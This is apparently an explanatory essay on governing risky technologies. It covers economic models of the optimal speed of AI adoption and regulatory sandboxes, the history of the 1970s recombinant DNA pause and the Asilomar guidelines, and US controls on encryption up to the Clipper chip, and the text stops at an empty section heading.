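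Acemoglu and Lensman put numbers into the model in their 2023 working paper. They set the initial probability of disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. They assumed that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, that half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back to the old one, and that yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Under these assumptions, the economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt the new technology if that technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. The version published in 2024 has the same assumptions and results.

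Their formula also gives the path along the way, provided no disaster occurs:

| Quiet years | Believed chance of disaster | Sectors that should have adopted, at 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Adoption is slow at first partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. At 2.6% growth, it is only about 13% better after 20 years, so a sector gains little by switching early, and even a modest risk outweighs that gain. A technology that was much better from the start would justify faster adoption.

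### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for adopting a technology more slowly when it improves faster. Damage grows with the technology's capability, so a disaster does more harm if the technology has improved quickly. And when output grows quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of it.

The effect holds within the model, but its size depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. When people discount the future at 4%, a loss that grows at 3.8% a year has a total value of 500 times the first year's loss, compared with only about 71 times at 2.6% growth. Economists often disagree about the discount rate, and raising it to 5% removes the paradox in this example. The same formula then gives full adoption in about 32 years at 3.8% growth and 36 years at 2.6%, so the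 technology that grows faster should again spread sooner.

The result also requires damage to be large and to rise with capability. If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in their *Online Appendix* that the same is true if damage is a fixed amount, in which case adoption should also be much quicker overall. They argue that many of the feared dangers of AI grow with its capability, which seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation. This is less obvious for harms such as pupils practising their writing less, since a mediocre chatbot may do as much damage as a brilliant one.

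So the figures of 40 and 60 years are best read as an illustration. The more robust finding is that a government can have good reason to let a promising technology spread gradually, even if it has no special dislike of risk.

### Firms and the order of adoption

In this model, unregulated firms adopt too early because each considers only the damage it would bear itself. In one illustration, where a firm bears the square root of the damage to society, firms finish adopting roughly 12 years too soon at 2.6% growth and almost 20 years too soon at 3.8%. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so they would be among the first to adopt the technology when they should be among the last.

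A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets a different rate for each sector, but setting those rates requires a great deal of information. A uniform tax slows adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox," in which sectors where little could go wrong may adopt freely and the rest have to wait until a set date. They prove that some such sandbox is better than no regulation, although a government could still choose the wrong sectors or the wrong date.

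### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. But it means that people in their model learn only by waiting.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans changes this assumption. He supposes that people discover harm only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. A government may then want people to adopt a technology even if it expects the technology to do more harm than good. For example, suppose the technology brings a benefit of 10 per period, but there is a 40% chance that it also does 30 worth of harm every period. Using it for one period loses 2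 on average. But if full use reveals whether the harm is real, and people can then stop, there is a 60% chance that they go on to gain another 10 in the next period. That chance is worth 6, so the trial is worth 4 overall.

Gans compares how fast people should adopt a technology when they can learn about it and when they cannot. He calls a government optimistic if current evidence leads it to expect more benefit than harm.

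| | If people can reverse adoption | If people cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by using | Faster | Slower if the government is optimistic, often faster if it is pessimistic |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Slower if the government is optimistic, no change if it is pessimistic |

The kind of learning that matters more depends on the harm. Laboratory tests work well for products that behave much the same outside the laboratory, as most drugs and building materials do. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once millions use it. AI developers can test whether a model helps with dangerous biology before they release it, but nobody could have measured its effect on the hiring of young writers until employers were using it.

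Learning by using is subject to Collingridge's dilemma, which Gans illustrates with nuclear power. The light-water reactor took the lead because engineers had developed it for submarines, although heavy-water reactors were at first cheaper to run and probably safer. He suggests that governments pay for research on alternative designs so that there is something to switch to.

Gans prefers to deal with harm after it occurs where possible. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), he compares two versions of a new technology, either of which might be harmful. A ban on the leading version pushes people towards a rival whose harms are just as unknown, whereas liability makes developers weigh the possible harm themselves. He first concluded that liability and similar measures work better than advance restrictions in "most scenarios", but softened this to "many scenarios" in a later abstract.

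### Limited trials

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles doubt that liability is enough, because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else. A company that is sure its product is harmless expects never to pay damages, so liability does not slow it down. They show that a tax charged in advance could correct for this only if the regulator knew what each developer believed. The correct tax would be higher for optimists, so developers would have a reason to pretend to be worried.

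Guerreiro and colleagues' solution has two stages. The regulator first decides whether a product may go straight to the public or must be tried with a limited group of users. After the trial, it uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. This is closer to what regulators usually mean by a sandbox. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since done the same. Companies sometimes run such trials voluntarily, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

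A trial can be valuable even when adoption is permanent. In the two-period example, suppose the danger can be discovered only through use, so that waiting is worth 0 and full adoption is worth 6. The government could instead let a tenth of the economy adopt the technology, which yields 1 in the first period. If this trial is certain to reveal whether the technology is dangerous, the government then expands adoption only if the technology is safe, which adds 8. The risk of being stuck with a tenth of the damage subtracts 1.2. The total is 7.8, which is more than either waiting or full adoption yields.

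This works only if a small trial reveals a lot. If a trial with a tenth of the users had only a tenth of the chance of discovering the danger, it would be worth just 0.6, and full adoption would be better. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first users reveal the most. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since a few thousand conversations should reveal the problem, but much less so for political polarisation, which might not appear until half the country was using the product.

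They also assume that the regulator can end a product's effects by withdrawing it after the trial, which would not be true of a model whose weights had been published. The trial itself can cause harm, as the breach of Hugging Face showed.

The recommendation depends a good deal on the details. Guerreiro and colleagues found in the first version of their paper (2023) that neither testing nor regulatory approval was sufficient, and they favoured mandatory testing combined with liability.

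### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In practice, people learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it, and a regulator rarely knows how much a developer has learned. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for rules that would work reasonably well no matter what the developer knew.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) identify a danger they call weak optimism, in which each step without an accident makes the developer just confident enough to take another, even though the regulator would stop if it had the same information. They show that an ordinary tax on development may fail to prevent this, and that the losses can then be unlimited. A hard quota prevents it. Below the quota, the developer should pay no extra tax for going further, so that its decision to continue or stop depends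 on what it learns about the technology.

That model has no separate role for the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds one. A developer can scale a technology up, which cannot be reversed, or keep it at the same scale and wait, which postpones the benefits. Both choices provide information. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, and that pace becomes the developer's speed limit. The developer may go more slowly, and the limit changes as the regulator learns more.

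By their first theorem, no other system of taxes and limits guarantees society a better worst-case result. This holds no matter what extra information the developer has, how much more it stands to gain from success than society does, or how much less it stands to lose from harm. If the developer goes as fast as the limit allows, society does as well as it would with the regulator in charge. If the developer goes more slowly, it must have a reason, such as bad news or the hope of learning something important soon. Since the developer is more willing to take risks than society is, any reason that slows it down would also justify the delay for society.

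The second theorem shows that, among the policies with this guarantee, the moving speed limit is the only one that the regulator would never later have reason to replace with something clearly better. The proof covers technologies with a finite number of possible scales. Under other policies, a developer that expects the rule to change may speed up or stop early to influence the new one. The speed limit's stability is a practical advantage because a legislature cannot easily bind its successors.

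Scaling up slowly also gives people time to develop vaccines, safety techniques or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a moving limit is still the best policy when this benefit is included.

The theorems support a type of rule but do not specify the limit it should set. The right limit could be high enough never to affect anyone, or low enough to stop development for years. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that where to set it, who should decide and how to enforce it remain open questions. They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, shortly before the breach of Hugging Face, which makes the claim about harm harder to defend but is also an example of people learning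 from stronger systems.

### What the models assume away

All of these models include only one government. If other countries don't wait, a government that does gives up the benefits and may suffer the harm anyway.

The models also largely leave out the regulator's own mistakes. Guerreiro and colleagues measure society's welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so those beliefs cannot be wrong in their model. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for a regulator that knows less than the developer, but not for one that misreads the evidence it has. In the two-period example, mistakes in either direction cause losses. An official who puts the danger at 20% when it is really 10% will wait and lose 4, while one who puts it at 10% when it is really 20% will adopt at once and lose 2. Being too cautious is the worse error there, although a larger possible disaster would reverse that.

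The hardest problem is that people can't update their beliefs about an outcome they haven't thought of. Acemoglu and Lensman treat each year without a disaster as evidence that one is less likely, which is reasonable if people know what to watch for. But chlorofluorocarbons were used for about 40 years without apparent harm before chemists worked out what they did to the ozone layer. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, those years would have cut the estimated chance of disaster from 20% to about 3%, while the gases were building up in the atmosphere.

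## The pause on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s

Unlike the users of chlorofluorocarbons, who suspected no harm, molecular biologists in the early 1970s could imagine several ways recombinant DNA research might spread disease or cancer. They had hardly any evidence on whether it could. In July 1974 a group of them announced that they would put off certain experiments and asked scientists everywhere to do the same. The US government later turned their precautions into rules, most of which it had relaxed by 1982.

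### The technique and the fears

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, describes the usual procedure:

1. Researchers take a small piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell, such as a plasmid (a ring of DNA from a bacterium), and cut it open with an enzyme.
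2. They cut up DNA from another organism so that its ends stick to those of the opened plasmid, and join the two.
3. They put the combined DNA into a host cell. As the host multiplies, so do the foreign genes.

The host was usually K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread far from the laboratory.

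The first alarm concerned an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing in 1971. He planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object that the virus's genes might end up in a bacterium that lives in people. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiment.

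The best evidence about SV40 came from accidentally contaminated polio vaccine. Manufacturers had grown early batches in monkey cells, some of which carried the virus, and millions of people received the vaccine in the 1950s. Researchers had found no sign of extra cancers among them. This was reassuring about the virus, but nobody knew what its genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that when Boyer described the method at a conference that June, someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. The scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

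### The Berg letter

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria combinations of antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would hold back some worthwhile research.

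The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to have the hazards tested and to write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting to be held early in 1975.

Compliance was voluntary, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that scientists everywhere observed the halt. In France, the state agency that reviewed research grants imposed a similar halt. Some scientists still resented the halt. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, wrote to *Nature* that he wished the statement had been less pompous.

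### The Asilomar conference

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. About 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. A panel proposed a long list of restrictions, and Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that can cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the pause without such restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

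Two things helped the participants agree. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, advocated using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which offered a way to restart research that would otherwise have stayed blocked. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits and government regulation that might follow an accident. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

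On the last morning they agreed by an overwhelming majority to resume most of the work, with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the full statement, including Watson and Cohen, who protested that he could not support it without seeing the wording. The next day a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

### How graduated containment worked

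The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended that researchers match the strength of the barriers around an experiment to its estimated hazard. They would start with strict standards and adjust them as they learned more, and would postpone experiments that seemed too dangerous for any existing barrier.

In June 1976 the NIH turned this into detailed guidelines, somewhat stricter than the Asilomar statement. They used four levels of physical containment:

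- **P1:** the standard practices of a microbiology laboratory.
- **P2:** some extra precautions, such as avoiding procedures that put droplets into the air.
- **P3:** a laboratory at lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air leaks in and not out.
- **P4:** airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving, as for the most dangerous known germs.

Even the simpler precautions were new to some laboratories. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs, and Fredrickson recalls them drawing up cultures by mouth through a tube, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

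The second barrier was the host. At the lowest level, EK1, researchers used ordinary K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut, with plasmids or viruses that do not spread easily. EK2 required a version so weakened that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At that rate, a hundred accidents that each released a million bacteria would leave about one survivor. EK3 required the same weakness, confirmed by tests in animals or people. The two barriers were meant to back each other up, since a bacterium that escaped through a broken filter would still probably die.

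The guidelines then gave each type of experiment a level on both scales. The table shows some of the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers put random fragments of an organism's DNA into *E. coli* without knowing which genes the fragments contain.

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
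| Most plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Most fish, reptiles and amphibians | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P3 or P4 | EK3 with P3, EK2 with P4 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because it was the most likely to contain viruses or genes that could affect people. Researchers could work under looser conditions if they removed some of the uncertainty. For example, if they purified a single piece of bird DNA to 99% and showed that it carried no harmful genes, they could drop one level on either scale.

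The guidelines prohibited six kinds of experiment for the time being, including work with DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, the transfer of genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum, and any deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment. Researchers could not grow more than ten litres of a culture known to make harmful products unless the advisory committee granted an exception. Britain's separate guidelines did not prohibit any experiments outright.

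Some permitted experiments were also nearly impossible at first because they depended on safety technology that was not yet widely available. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 host for approval, so researchers could do shotgun experiments with primate DNA only in the few existing P4 laboratories.

Graduated containment also addressed a problem that Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, described in a 1987 book: nobody could find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some. *Trust in Science*, a later article on gene editing, treats containment as the answer because it let scientists study a possible danger while limiting the damage if it proved real.

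### How the rules loosened

The 1976 guidelines called for a review at least once a year, but easing them took longer. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), reports that by 1978 people had found the original rules unnecessarily restrictive, and that the rules needed a built-in procedure for changing them. The version that took effect in December 1978 included one. The NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before the advisory committee met, the committee discussed it in public, and the NIH director decided whether to adopt it. The NIH also added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists.

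The NIH then relaxed its rules quickly. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12 from the guidelines. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the remaining guidelines into a voluntary code. The committee considered several versions of the proposal and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

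### Who had to comply

The guidelines bound the NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded, but they were not law. Researchers who broke them risked losing their funding, which gave the NIH a great deal of power because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. Other federal agencies soon applied the same rules to the research they supported. European countries could choose between the American and British guidelines, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European response.

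Private companies did not have to comply, but Johnson found that most chose to. For some, this was a sacrifice. An account included in *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977) describes companies that wanted to use *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that make many antibiotics, as hosts but could not, because the guidelines required P4 laboratories and safety tests that nobody yet knew how to carry out.

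Several members of Congress wanted a law that would cover everyone. Their bills in 1977 and 1978 proposed measures ranging from a complete moratorium, pending a study of the risks, to licences for researchers and laboratories. Two bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In 1980 a senator introduced a much weaker bill that would only have required companies to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on it.

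By then some of the most worried scientists had changed their minds. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had answered the Berg letter with a 16-page memorandum that argued for tighter restrictions. He later concluded that experiments with K-12 were harmless, and wrote to criticise how the bills in Congress defined recombinant DNA.

### The citizens' review in Cambridge

Local government went further. On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, filled city hall for a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a recombinant DNA laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of Harvard, warned that scientists might create something that would get out of control.

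Two weeks later the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* records that the halt applied only to experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment. The council later extended it for another three months.

The council also set up a review board of seven residents. According to Cambridge Day, they included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician, and none had experience in biology research. They ran the review like a jury and heard both sides. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

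In February 1977, the Cambridge city council voted 9 to 0 to make almost all of the review board's recommendations law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, including those that private companies paid for. It required at least an EK2 host for any P3 experiment and banned experiments that the NIH considered more hazardous than P3. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratory. When the NIH relaxed its requirements for an experiment, researchers in Cambridge also needed approval from a city committee. The council revived the review board in 1980 to consider commercial manufacture, as McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*.

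### What researchers learned about the hazards

Scientists got much of their reassurance about K-12 from infectious disease specialists. Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, had already presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The panel on plasmids had made similar calculations, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for anyone to reflect on them properly. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, experts concluded that there was no serious danger of turning K-12 into an epidemic germ.

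Research using recombinant DNA also eased fears about putting human genes into bacteria. Berg and Singer describe the unexpected discovery that the genes of humans and other vertebrates contain interruptions, which a cell has to edit out before it can use the gene. Bacteria cannot do this, so a random piece of human DNA is unlikely to produce a working protein in *E. coli*. Biologists also found that genes sometimes move between species in nature, which made the experiments seem less unprecedented.

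The official safety tests are more disputed. Grist, in an account hostile to the researchers, cites the historian Susan Wright's finding that the scientists planning the tests chose weakened bacteria over known disease germs partly for political reasons. One of them called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that some of the test animals still developed tumours. Tests of weakened bacteria could not show that it was safe to put dangerous genes into a strain that already causes disease, but they were relevant to most laboratory work at the time because most laboratories used K-12.

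By 1995, Berg and Singer could point to millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. While containment was strict, a clean record might have meant either that the work was safe or that the barriers were effective. The record after 1981 is better evidence that the work was safe, because most experiments with E. coli K-12 no longer needed special barriers and still caused no known harm. It is much weaker evidence about experiments with dangerous germs, which laboratories continued to do under tight control.

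### How well the pause worked

Berg and Singer, who helped organise Asilomar, regard it as a success because, in their view, scientists acted prudently, the public got a serious debate, Congress passed no restrictive laws, and officials relaxed the rules once they knew more. But the scientists' caution may also have caused some of the political trouble they were pleased to escape. The public learned from the Berg letter that leading biologists were afraid of their own work, and about five years of angry argument followed. Distillations recounts that when a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said it had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

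The pause is easier to defend than the guidelines. It lasted about seven months and stopped two types of experiment that scientists could take up again later, so it kept options open and did little harm. The original guidelines stayed in force for two and a half years, affected a much larger share of biology and required expensive laboratories. The main danger they guarded against seems not to have existed, at least for E. coli K-12. Fredrickson argues that the Asilomar decisions should not be judged by later findings. That is fair to the people who had to vote that morning, but it does not explain why a meeting about possible epidemics included so few specialists in them.

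Berg chose the participants himself, and almost all were leading molecular biologists. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, later suggested that the organisers could have sought nominations from health organisations and invited environmental groups, though he accepted that they might then have lost control of the agenda. The Cambridge review suggests that the organisers had less to fear from outsiders than they thought. Seven residents with no background in the subject reached a position close to the NIH's, although they had its guidelines to work from.

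The organisers also left the ethics of altering plants, animals and people off the agenda. Berg and Singer say this was deliberate, partly because there was no time and partly because such uses were speculative and a long way off. The narrow agenda probably helped 150 people agree in three and a half days. It also meant that the rules dealt with laboratory accidents and were little help in later disputes over what the technique should be used for, such as those over genetically modified crops.

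The neglect of the risk of weapons is harder to excuse, because containment works only if the people in the laboratory want to keep the organism in. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that people at the time completely ignored deliberate misuse. In June 1982, the NIH committee did consider a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. It decided against the ban because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited such work, though the Soviet Union, which had joined the treaty, was secretly violating it.

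### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to reconsider the 1975 conference. The organisers tried to correct some of its omissions. They invited a more varied group, including many younger researchers, and the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists biological weapons and the use of engineered organisms outside containment among the topics. Cohen's (2025) *Fifty years after ‘Asilomar,’ scientists meet again to debate biotech's modern-day threats* describes a mock burial on the beach, where about 75 participants threw sand into a pit to bid farewell to the 1975 meeting.

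Historians have also become more critical of the lessons people draw from Asilomar. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that its real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, rather than the particular rules they wrote. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale no longer thinks researchers alone should decide how science moves forward. He told Michigan Public (2025) that only "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work in 1975, so it was possible to keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widely available, and he finds it hard to imagine such a meeting happening again.

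## Government controls on encryption from the 1970s to 2026

Cryptography, the study of secret codes, was a small field outside government in 1975. Intelligence agencies did most of the advanced work and kept it secret. Over the next 25 years the US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption by reviewing academic papers, restricting exports and arranging to hold copies of users' keys. By January 2000 it had abandoned most of these efforts. In 2026 it reportedly asked AI companies to pause research that might weaken encryption.

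### Keys and key lengths

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The scrambling algorithm can be public. In older systems the sender and the recipient use the same key, so they first have to find a safe way to share it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has two related keys, one public and one private. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can unscramble it. This lets two strangers communicate secretly over an open network, which online banking and shopping depend on.

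A key's length is the number of binary digits, or bits, in it. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys of *n* bits. An eavesdropper who knows the algorithm can try the keys one after another. The table assumes a computer that tries a billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
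| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, though it is only about three times as long. Long keys protect a message only if the algorithm has no mathematical weakness that lets an eavesdropper avoid trying every key. Public-key systems need longer keys for the same protection.

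### What governments feared

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government, and the police tap telephones with a court's permission. Officials expected strong encryption to make both kinds of eavesdropping useless. Their position was closer to uncertainty than to ignorance, because they knew what harm they feared but not how many people would use encryption or whether investigators would find other ways to get the same information.

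Encryption also protects banks, companies and the government itself, and the NSA was responsible for that protection too. The two jobs conflicted in the 1970s, when the government wanted a standard cipher for its unclassified data. IBM had developed one with a 128-bit key. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a briefing for Congress last updated in 2001, IBM reportedly shortened the key to 56 bits after discussions with the NSA. Critics suspected that the agency wanted a cipher it could break. Although the shorter key made the cipher weaker, cryptographers learned much later that the final design resisted a kind of attack that only IBM and the NSA had known about.

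### Voluntary review of academic papers

In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might break arms export law by publishing papers on cryptography. The next year the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. It lifted both after protests.

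The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried negotiation. He argued in public that unrestricted publication could damage national security. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group in 1980. The group considered a compulsory system but in 1981 recommended a voluntary one. Authors would send the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency could ask them to change or withhold material, but they were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would discourage research.

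This was a mild restriction that officials could easily have ended, and it let the NSA see what academics were discovering. The agency asked for changes to only a few papers. But the system worked only if everyone who had a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish new cipher designs by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. Xerox agreed, but an outside reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

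Review could not have preserved the government's monopoly for long. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had invented public-key cryptography by the early 1970s and kept it secret. Diffie, Hellman and others independently found the same ideas within a few years.

### Export controls and the 40-bit limit

Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States. Companies needed a licence to sell it abroad because the government classified nearly all encryption as a munition. The State Department issued the licences with advice from the NSA. The Congressional Research Service found that the department's general policy was to allow the export of commercial products with 40-bit keys, with some exceptions for banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

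A 40-bit key was too short to protect anything valuable for long. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 ordinary university computers to find one that a security company had set as a challenge. It took him three and a half hours.

The rule also weakened encryption inside the United States. Software companies disliked making two versions of a product, and some sold the weak one everywhere. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered Americans a stronger version, but they had to confirm their eligibility to download it, and many used the export version instead.

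The controls covered technical data as well as products. Showing such data to a foreigner counted as an export, even in the United States, so a cryptographer might need a licence to speak at a conference. But the government let people export printed books. The engineer Phil Karn could export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers, but the State Department refused to let him export the same code on a disk. Supporters of PGP, a free program for encrypting email, used this exception in 1997 when they printed its source code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages.

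### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to give the public strong encryption but keep a way for the government to read it. NSA engineers had designed the Clipper chip, which manufacturers could put in telephones. It used an 80-bit key and a secret algorithm, and worked as follows:

1. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split this key in two and gave each half to a different federal agency to hold. This arrangement is called key escrow.
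2. During a call, the chip encrypted the conversation with a temporary key. It also sent a copy of the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key.
3. Police with legal authority to tap the call could collect both halves of the permanent key, unlock the temporary key and listen.

Technology companies, privacy groups and politicians of both parties opposed the Clipper chip, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015). The paper openly supports strong encryption, but the breadth of the opposition is not in dispute. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after hearing what it did. Foreign customers had reason to avoid a telephone that the US government could tap, and outside experts could not properly check the chip's algorithm because it was secret.

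Another basic problem was that the chip was voluntary, so criminals could use something else. Officials hoped that large government orders would make it cheap and common enough for criminals to use it out of convenience, as they used ordinary telephones. This hope had some basis, since many criminals are careless, but it depended on the chip dominating the market, and hardly anyone outside government bought one.

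In May 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper chip that let users keep its strong encryption while blocking the government's access. Kehl and colleagues call this the death blow. Engineers could probably have fixed the flaw, but customers still would not have wanted the chip.

The administration kept the idea but later proposed that approved private organisations hold the keys. Companies that agreed to this could export stronger products. Businesses had some use for spare keys, because employees lose theirs. But in 1997 a group of prominent cryptographers argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery* that police would need fast, secret access to the keys of a vast number of users, which no business required. Nobody had run such a system on that scale, and every store of keys would attract thieves.

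### The National Research Council study

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, for an independent review of encryption policy. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified information, although officials had often implied that critics would change their minds if they could see the secret evidence. Thirteen of the review committee's 16 members had security clearances and received classified briefings.

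The committee found that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It accepted that encryption would make some police and intelligence work harder, but found that encryption would also prevent crimes such as industrial espionage and protect the networks the country depended on. The committee recommended that no law prevent Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption within the United States. It wanted the government to test key escrow on its own communications before pressing anyone else to adopt it.

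It advised relaxing export controls gradually without abolishing them. It said companies should be able to export 56-bit products easily, and stronger ones to approved customers who would provide decrypted data when legally required to. The government soon relaxed the controls further than this.

### Code as speech

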